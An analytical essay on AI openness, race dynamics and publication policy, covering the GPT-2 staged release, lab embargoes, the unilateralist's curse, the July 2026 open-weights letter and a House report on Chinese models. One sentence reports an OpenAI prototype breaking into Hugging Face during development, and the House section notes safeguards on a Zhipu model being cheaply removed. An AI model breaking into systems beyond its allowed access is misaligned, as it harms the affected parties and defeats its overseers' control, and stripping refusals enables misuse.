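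A quarrel inside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was meant "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one at DeepMind. But they told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him the same power, and that his assurances were inconsistent with how hard he had bargained for control. Sutskever and Brockman had all of OpenAI's code, but they still wanted limits on what one person could do with the resulting AI.

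### Goals, plans and source code

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom separates the kinds of openness that might build trust from the kinds that mainly help others build AI. He thinks openness about values, goals and governance is generally welcome, because it helps projects whose aims appeal to many people and reduces the pressure to cut corners. Openness about safety techniques also seems unambiguously good to him if it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but has mixed effects on the race to develop AI. His worry that openness would make that race closer applies mainly to source code and scientific methods.

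The race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013 gives a rough idea of what is at stake in this distinction. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster depends only on the ratio *m*/*e*, where *m* is the range of the teams' capabilities and *e* is the enmity between them. Suppose *m* starts at 2 and *e* at 1:

| What the release does | *m* | *e* | Risk of disaster |
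|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Builds trust, reveals no methods | 2 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Reveals methods, builds no trust | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Reveals methods and builds trust | 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

If publishing code halves the range, it must also halve enmity to keep the risk the same. A statement of goals that halved enmity without changing the range would nearly halve the risk. The 0.5 figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much any kind of openness changes enmity between AI developers.

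Developers can also state goals they don't hold, so a rival may ignore such statements. Bostrom suggests giving competitors a real stake in each other's success, for example through cross-holdings of stock or joint research ventures. Competitors who would profit from a rival's success have less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it.

A lasting commitment to publish could do something similar, since everybody would expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI. But Bostrom points out that a policy of openness can't serve as a commitment if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI's private plan in January 2016 to publish early and become less open later had this defect. The plan would limit how much the laboratory's later work helped others, but a rival who knew of it would have no reason to expect a share of the final system.

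### Disclosure without code

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information but not to publish their code or weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

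These laws make a company's promises somewhat more believable. A rival can read what the company has promised, and an employee who sees it break a promise has some protection for saying so. But a framework can be vague, and a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation is small for a company of that size. Amodei has called transparency laws, along with export controls on chips and the collection of labour-market data, "not enough", though for a time they felt like all that was possible.

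Companies could go further by letting an outsider watch their unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator such as METR inside a company to tell others how far its internal research has got. In their model, a firm is tempted to break an understanding to go slowly because it can race undetected for a time, and the evaluator would shorten that time. If the firms have agreed to keep pace with safety research, and that is half their full speed, a firm that secretly races for eight months gains a lead worth four months of full-speed work.

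How much delay the understanding can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 40% a year to its profits, its rival's progress takes away 20%, and firms discount the future at 25% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives:

| Yearly risk of disaster once AI is ahead of safety research | Longest hidden period at which both firms still go slowly |
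|---|---|
| Below 10% | None, they race anyway |
| 11% | About 8 months |
| 15% | About 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any length |

An evaluator would therefore matter most when firms think racing is only slightly worse for them than going slowly. Firms that think racing is very dangerous can hold back without seeing each other's work, and disclosure will not stop firms that think it is fairly safe.

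Governments face the same uncertainty about each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the same two agreements from the Chinese side. Neither agreement requires either country to hand over technology.

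A channel like this could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. A government that receives an explanation also needs some way to check it.

State disclosure laws and a telephone line would not reveal a military project that a government wanted to hide. Anthropic has argued that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army. This worry is reasonable, but such distrust gives American developers a reason to hurry whether or not the model exists.

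### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also share some discoveries with a rival that agrees to stop pursuing the most powerful form of AI. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models this bargain between two states.

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge that grows one discovery at a time. In every period:

- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. The research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
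- Each advance at the front has some chance of turning out to be transformative AI, and nobody knows beforehand which advance it will be. The state that gets there first gains in every later period, and the other state loses.
- The state that is ahead can give discoveries to the other. A discovery brings in a fixed amount per period, which a state keeps for itself while it alone has the discovery and splits once both have it.

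Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader never hands over the final discovery, transformative AI itself. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and an advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The bargain therefore lasts 25 periods on average. Each state that does research imposes an expected accident loss of 0.25 per period on both states, so having only one do research cuts each state's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, so handing one over lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period and raises the laggard's by the same amount.

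The bargain works in this example only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the laggard is just one discovery behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. The leader would rather stop sharing if it is three or more ahead, since it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

In the example, losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 per period. If the loss were only 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it would have too little to fear from losing. The outcome also depends on the value of ordinary AI discoveries. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without payment, and if they are worth too much, both states race whatever the gap.

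Paying the laggard in cash may not work. The gap would widen while the laggard did no research, until the leader could stop paying without fear of being overtaken. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing before then. The leader can foresee that and may never pay. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also found cases where cash works and sharing technology doesn't.

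Neither state necessarily needs to see everything the other does. A laggard may have little to gain from secret research if transformative AI is many periods away, or if an accident would be damaging and reveal the research. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. This arrangement is fragile because a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating.

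The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and several of them could have built a bomb within years. The final text promised these countries "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, and nine have them.

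Scholars disagree about how much of this success came from sharing technology. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. Security guarantees also kept some countries from building weapons. Some research cited by Stafford and Trager suggests that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a programme.

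AI may be harder than nuclear technology to divide into safe and dangerous parts. An older general-purpose model can help write the code and training data for a newer one, whereas a power station can't help design a bomb. A leader that shared such models in return for a laggard abandoning its project might speed up that project instead.

The model also gives little support to publishing code for everyone. The laggard holds back because the leader could stop sharing. If the leader publishes its discoveries on the internet, the laggard gets them even if it races, so it no longer has that reason to hold back. Releases by other companies would have a similar effect, since the laggard would no longer need the leader's discoveries.

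### Who would control the AI

Even if the bargain works, it leaves a single state in control of transformative AI, which many supporters of openness would consider a failure. If AI can do most of the work that governments and armies now need people for, whoever controls the best systems may no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Customers of a closed model depend on its owner, who can raise the price, change the model or cut them off, whereas people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

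Musk made an early version of this argument in December 2015, when he drafted a statement that OpenAI's philosophy was to spread AI widely "as an extension of all individual human wills" so that its power would not be overly concentrated. He told Levy that if everyone had AI powers, no small set of people could have "AI superpower". The founders' private plans were less democratic. In June 2015, Musk had agreed to Altman's proposal that five people, including Altman, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious.

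Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI, but he doubts that power would spread evenly. When algorithms are shared, the main advantage is having processors, so power would mostly go to governments and companies that are already rich. Some people may prefer that to rule by whichever laboratory happens to make a breakthrough, since processors are spread over many countries and owners.

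Openness could also help a very small group win. If groups keep their work secret, each has to make every discovery itself, which favours large groups. If the chance of winning grows with the square of a group's size, a team of 10 competing with a team of 100 wins about 1% of the time. If both build on the same published ideas and only one final insight is missing, the chance might grow in proportion to size, and the small team would win about 9% of the time. This matters only if the small team can also get enough processors, which looks much less likely than it did in 2017, judging by what frontier companies now spend on them.

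Bostrom's larger worry is that spreading power makes global agreement harder. If a future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent powers may be unable to stop one of them from using it. He also doubts that competing AIs would protect people by keeping each other in check, unless a state was strong enough to enforce the law on all of them. He compares people without such a state to the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which sought safety by attaching themselves to a strong power. He concludes that, for someone whose main aim is to reduce existential risk, the political effects of a closer race seem negative overall.

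Amodei has conceded part of the argument about concentrated power. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that he was uneasy at how power in the AI industry had become concentrated "overnight". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei thinks AI naturally concentrates power because models improve as developers spend more on them. He thinks open weights are a bit better in this respect but merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity. He would prefer rules that limit what frontier companies can do.

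This view suits a company that sells a closed model, but it is probably right about building new frontier systems. It is less convincing about using existing ones. A hospital or a small country can't train a rival to Claude, but it can run an open model on its own machines and keep working without an American company's permission. Open weights may therefore make people less dependent on a few suppliers while doing little to stop those suppliers from getting much further ahead.

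### Comparing extinction with permanent rule

In 2015, Alexander argued in response to Musk that a Google takeover would be far less bad than human extinction. This implies that preventing such a takeover is not worth much extra risk of extinction.

Suppose a release raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 12% and lowers the chance that a small group rules permanently from 20% to 10%. The release is worthwhile if permanent rule is more than a fifth as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks it is a twentieth as bad should keep the system closed, and someone who thinks it is half as bad should publish. But if the release raises the chance of extinction by only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because few developers could afford to use the system, both should publish.

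How bad the rule would be depends on who rules and for how long. A company that dominated the world for ten years and then lost power would be far less bad than extinction. A cruel regime that used AI to make revolt impossible forever might be almost as bad, and it would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Alexander's comparison is most persuasive for rulers who are tolerable or temporary.

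A small group also has to be able to control an AI to rule through it. If the fall from 20% to 10% assumes that somebody has solved the control problem, and the chance of that is only 30%, the release lowers the chance of permanent rule by 3 percentage points instead of 10. Permanent rule would then have to be at least two-thirds as bad as extinction to justify the release. So the easier people expect control to be, the more reason they have to worry about who holds the power, compared with whether anyone builds the system at all.

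People who fear concentrated power also disagree about whose power to fear. In 2015 Altman wanted to keep Google from being the first to develop advanced AI. According to The Decoder, one of Amodei's two "nightmare scenarios" is that an authoritarian state, especially China, builds more powerful models than the United States and uses them for military superiority or surveillance. Someone with Altman's fear might publish code to help Google's competitors, while someone with Amodei's might withhold it to preserve an American lead. Publishing can't favour one side, because Google and the Chinese government can also download the code and have the data centres to use it.

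## What to release, when, to whom, and who decides

A laboratory that puts its code online helps everyone who can use it, including people it would rather not help. It can avoid some of this without keeping silent altogether. The main options are:

- Withhold some components, for example by publishing weights but not training data.
- Delay publication until the work gives rivals less of an advantage.
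- Release in stages, starting with a weaker version.
- Restrict access to chosen people, who can use the system but don't get a copy.
- Publish safety work only.
- Keep everything secret by default and make exceptions.

DeepSeek withheld R1's data and detailed settings. This gained it only about three months and left outside reviewers unable to trace the cause of R1's security flaws.

### GPT-2 in stages

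The best-known staged release is OpenAI's GPT-2. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, describes its first eight months. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version with 117 million parameters and the code for running it, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and key parts of the dataset. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters and offered the two largest to partners working on defences against misuse. It released the full model in November.

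OpenAI said it was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam, which are all kinds of misuse. Releasing a small model first is a sensible precaution against misuse because a small model writes less convincing text, but it does much less to slow down other developers. The small GPT-2 had the same basic design as the large one, so anyone with enough money could scale it up, as the two students at Brown did by August.

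The delay somewhat damaged OpenAI's reputation. Some critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". But several developers followed its example. The researchers who built Grover withheld their largest version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, a programmer who had replicated the largest GPT-2 on his own, planned to publish his model but decided against it to help establish a norm.

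AI21 Labs published a model with 345 million parameters, arguing that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were already that large. This is reasonable for a single release, since one more model of the same size adds little. But if every lab reasons this way, the lab most willing to publish sets the size limit for all of them.

### Delay and approval at DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. Former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look weak. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its competitive interests.

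A six-month embargo could matter a good deal. The best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so rivals might build a whole generation of models without the embargoed method, unless they found it themselves.

Whether DeepMind delays papers to protect its profits or to protect the public affects which papers it holds back, though not how long the delay lasts. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the withheld papers included work showing that Google's own models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such papers would help careful developers and outside reviewers, and most would probably do little to help anyone build a more powerful system.

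Crootof calls a related difficulty the pretext problem. A laboratory can overstate a danger to justify secrecy it wants for other reasons. As a partial remedy, Crootof suggests that the laboratory publish what the system can do and why it is withholding the rest. Others can then criticise weak reasons.

The embargo also harms other researchers. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Releasing AlphaFold had large benefits for science and presumably gave little help to developers of general AI. An embargo that covered only training methods would avoid most of this harm.

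Meta has also tightened its rules. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that its research laboratory FAIR had to put its work through additional review before publication. Some employees felt this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. LeCun, Meta's best-known researcher, considered resigning in September 2025, though partly over an appointment at the company. A laboratory that restricts publication may therefore lose people who can take their knowledge to a competitor, which would partly defeat the purpose of the restriction.

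Many newer companies hardly publish in journals. 许 (2026), in the China Science Daily article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team, which covered all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. The team counted papers on which a company's own researcher was the first or corresponding author, and more than half the companies had none. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had published five or more such papers.

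This overstates the secrecy, because the team did not count blog posts and technical reports, where companies often announce models and share code. But companies do have an incentive to keep research secret. One researcher quoted in the article pointed out that Google published the transformer in 2017 and nobody paid Google for the idea.

Companies can also restrict what their staff say about danger. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described objections at DeepMind's London laboratory to an agreement that forbids employees to disparage the company. Many employees had signed it as a condition of employment. Information hazards are a reason to keep a training method secret, but they give almost no support to a rule against criticism, because a warning that a model is unsafe rarely contains anything that would help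 a rival build one.

### Restricted access

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and limit who could use it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google can still change the model or switch it off, and no other developer gets the weights. But Google gives up sales to anyone without access, and most researchers can't study the model.

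Rivals who get access through a customer may still be able to distil the model, so the company has to choose its users carefully.

The public depends on the chosen reviewers to report what they find. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. The worry is legitimate, since an evaluator's report could reveal how a model works. A fairly simple compromise would let the company remove technical methods but not findings about the model's behaviour, and have someone independent settle disputes about which is which.

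### Safety work only, and secrecy by default

Anthropic has tried to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities work, to avoid speeding up AI progress. This policy helps other developers with safety but leaves them to do their own capabilities research. Anthropic presumably gives up some prestige and recruits, but it also protects its products from imitators, so it may lose less from the policy than a university would.

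The separation is never complete, since some safety research, such as the work on neurons, may also help people train stronger models.

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most results of its new research would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to publish them, usually for a specific safety benefit. It feared that insights into building AI that people can understand would also help others build more powerful AI. Under the new rule, researchers could pursue an idea without first working out whether it was safe to discuss.

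The drawback of this freedom was that outsiders could no longer judge the work. Donors had to trust that it was good, and other researchers couldn't correct its mistakes. At the end of 2020 MIRI said its leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to keep it as their main effort. Other groups could learn little about why it had failed, so they might try something similar and fail too.

Default secrecy seems most justified for a small group that expects to make unusual discoveries and has few rivals working on the same thing. It makes less sense for a large company whose competitors are running much the same experiments.

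### Starting open and closing later

A laboratory can also publish early and stop publishing later, as Sutskever proposed in 2016. Bostrom's point that early releases matter least supports this timing. But rivals who expect it to stop have little reason to believe a promise to share the final system.

China may soon limit overseas access to some of its most advanced models. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits, including on unreleased models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights on 27 July, a day early, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

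If that happens, foreign developers will keep the weights they already have but will not get the next version. Anyone who built a business expecting free upgrades will have to pay, switch or train their own model. A promise to keep releasing would be more reliable if it were backed by something the developer could not cancel, such as a contract with users.

### When not to open-source a model

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accept that openness has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they expect some future models to be too risky to release, at least at first. They worry mainly about extreme harm, such as large-scale physical injury or the disruption of essential services.

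One recommendation is that developers consider, before releasing a model's weights, how much damage people could do with it and whether a less risky method would provide the same benefits. The potential damage includes what people could do after fine-tuning the model to remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities. As for less risky methods, a developer that wants outside review could give researchers special access, and one that wants to share control could let the public take part in decisions about the model. A developer that withholds the weights can also reconsider as safeguards improve and society becomes better prepared.

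Seger and colleagues doubt that all developers will do this voluntarily, so they want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, through means such as liability law, licences and fines. They also want developers and open-source communities to agree on detailed standards for releasing each component, based on what people could do with different combinations.

The main objection is that a release should be compared with what would realistically happen without it, which still carries risk. Suppose a model's release would leave the chance of some attack at 3% a year, but existing open models have already raised it to 2.8%. Withholding the new model would lower the chance by only 0.2 percentage points and might deprive defenders of a useful tool. The closed model used in its place would also have risks. The July 2026 open letter warns that closed models can "fail in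 ways that outsiders cannot detect" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

That is a strong objection to withholding a model that resembles many others. It is weaker for the first model with a dangerous new ability, because nobody can recall the released weights by the time someone has demonstrated the harm.

The standard of demonstrated harm works especially badly when the harm is that a release helps other developers. A model might do no visible damage for a year while a careless laboratory uses it to build a successor. Seger and colleagues' assessment might also miss this, since it concentrates on misuse. Developers can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but not how many months its weights would save a rival. They could get a partial answer by testing how much the model speeds up AI research and asking whether a developer with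 its own data centre could use the release to train something better.

### Why one mistaken release is enough

Even if every laboratory applies a sensible test, one of them may get the answer wrong. Suppose ten groups hold the same dangerous result. It would be better if nobody published it, but each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%.

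Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It can happen even when no group is selfish or reckless. Each group honestly estimates the benefits and harms, and the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The more groups there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to be badly wrong.

The 65% depends on several assumptions:

- Publication by a single group does essentially all the harm.
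- No group can undo another's publication.
- The groups decide separately.
- Their mistakes are independent.
- Withholding really is the right choice.

Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. If all ten groups rely on the same argument and it has a 10% chance of misleading them, they all publish or all keep quiet, and the risk is 10%. If the groups form five pairs and each pair thinks alike, the risk is 41%. AI laboratories read the same papers and hire from one another, so their judgements will overlap, though their commercial positions differ.

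GPT-2 roughly fits the pattern. Leahy and the Grover researchers held back their largest models, but the Brown students thought that releasing a copy would do more good than harm, and their judgment was enough to put a model of that size online. It is unclear whether the release was a mistake, since the harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not obviously occur.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed several remedies. Groups can talk to each other first, so the most optimistic one hears what the others have noticed. A group that can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence before acting. To bring the total risk in the example down to 10%, each group would have to reduce its chance of a mistake to about 1%. Groups can also defer to a vote or to an institution they all accept.

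The choice of rule matters because withholding a beneficial result is a mistake too. If each of the ten groups misjudges a result 10% of the time, independently, the errors are:

| Who can release the result | Harmful result gets out | Beneficial result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 65% | almost never |
| At least six groups together | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten groups together | almost never | 65% |

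Giving every group a veto reduces the errors in one column but increases those in the other. A majority vote does far better in both columns, but only because the example assumes that the groups err independently and are bound by the vote. Real laboratories often don't know who else has a result, and asking may reveal that they have it themselves.

A careful group also can't achieve much alone. In the example, if one group always keeps quiet, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine publishes. The group might conclude that it may as well publish and take the credit. All ten can reason that way, so the argument for a shared rule is stronger than the argument for any one group holding back.

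Wasil and colleagues apply the curse to building AI as well as to publishing. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up and deploy a dangerous model.

They recommend that each laboratory set up a review board with members from its safety and security teams, and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before it publishes a paper or shares a model. They also suggest storing findings in private repositories that record the date. Researchers could then prove they were first without publishing, much as physicists could have done under Szilard's plan in 1939.

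A board may catch mistakes that an excited research team would miss. But if ten companies each have their own board, they still make ten separate decisions. The board members also work for the company, and may find it hard to block a release that their chief executive wants. Crootof mentions independent boards, governments and international bodies as possible alternatives, and suggests that different kinds of harm may need different institutions.

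### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, there was a public dispute in the United States over the government's role in such decisions, after reports that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The longer list of organisations that Microsoft published in August includes Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

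The signatories concede that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are difficult to trace. They argue against prohibition because attackers will have advanced AI anyway and defenders need comparable models. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves customers dependent on a few suppliers.

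They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

The letter presents help to other developers as one of the main benefits of release, saying that start-ups and universities can "build on advanced models without training one from scratch". The signatories do not discuss a developer who uses the same help to build something it can't control. They propose giving defenders better models, but as protection against attackers. This might also help contain a badly designed AI, but only if the defenders' own systems were reliable and nearly as capable.

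The public datasets, tools and compute that the letter requests would help followers more than weights alone would. Some of these resources would go to safety research, but the letter does not specify what share.

Many signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. Cognition, another signatory, sells a programming model built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so a ban on Chinese models could have hurt it directly. Google and OpenAI have more mixed interests. They earn money from closed models but also use open research, and would presumably like to avoid new restrictions on AI in general.

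### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his main fears, because a hostile government could still train a model in secret and the ban would be unlikely to cover criminals.

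Amodei proposed three other measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Act against industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Although the chip controls don't restrict publication, they bear most directly on help to developers, because compute is the largest remaining cost for a developer following others' work. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own chip production is limited.

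Distillation also matters to him because it takes much less compute than training from scratch, so Chinese developers can use it to build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

Both measures sort developers by country, which is a poor proxy for how careful they are. An American company with no interest in safety could buy as many chips as it could afford, while a careful Chinese laboratory could not. Someone who mainly fears military domination by China may accept this, but the controls do little about American developers who rush.

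In principle, mandatory tests would apply to careless developers everywhere. Amodei wants them to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, and to exempt less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. A test could stop a company from releasing a model that behaves dangerously, but it would be less useful against a safe model that helps someone else build an unsafe one, unless the testers looked for that. Tests before release also come too late if the model causes harm during development, as OpenAI's prototype did when it broke into Hugging Face.

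Amodei says the tests would need to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because that is in its own interest. This seems plausible for pathogens, but China would be harder to persuade to accept tests that slowed its efforts to catch up.

Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in these policies. It sells closed models at premium prices, and Axios reported that investors valued it at $965 billion in May, as it prepared to go public. A ban on Chinese models would have removed some cheap competitors, so Amodei was arguing against his company's short-term interest when he opposed one. But controls on chips and distillation would weaken the same competitors. Critics of his complaints about distillation note that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

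### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which caught on because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

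In one of their examples, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Moonshot and Alibaba may therefore not know who is building on their models, and the governments of the countries where this happens may not know either.

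The dependence is sometimes easy to end. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, but it said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figures that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year from the leading site for open models, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. The committees also cite an assessment that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Cutting its refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95% to 3–6% cost an estimated $4,400. That finding is about misuse, as are many of the report's security concerns.

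Two of the committees' complaints do concern help for AI developers. The committees accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and they want more scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Bot Mutiny says the report cites a press estimate of about $500 million a year for those sales. If the estimate is right, Chinese laboratories openly buy substantial help that rules about publication would not affect.

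The 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a national programme to build American open-weight models. According to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committees examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

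The committees don't sell models, but American developers could gain from both public support and restrictions on their competitors. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere have the opposite interest, because cheap Chinese models lower their costs.

The proposed American models would give companies an alternative supplier, but they would also be available to Moonshot, Alibaba and the Chinese army. If the American models were better than the Chinese ones, Chinese developers could study them, distil them and train them further, without needing fraudulent accounts. American buyers could use a bill of materials to check where a model came from, but it would not help the American developer find out who had used its weights to build another model.
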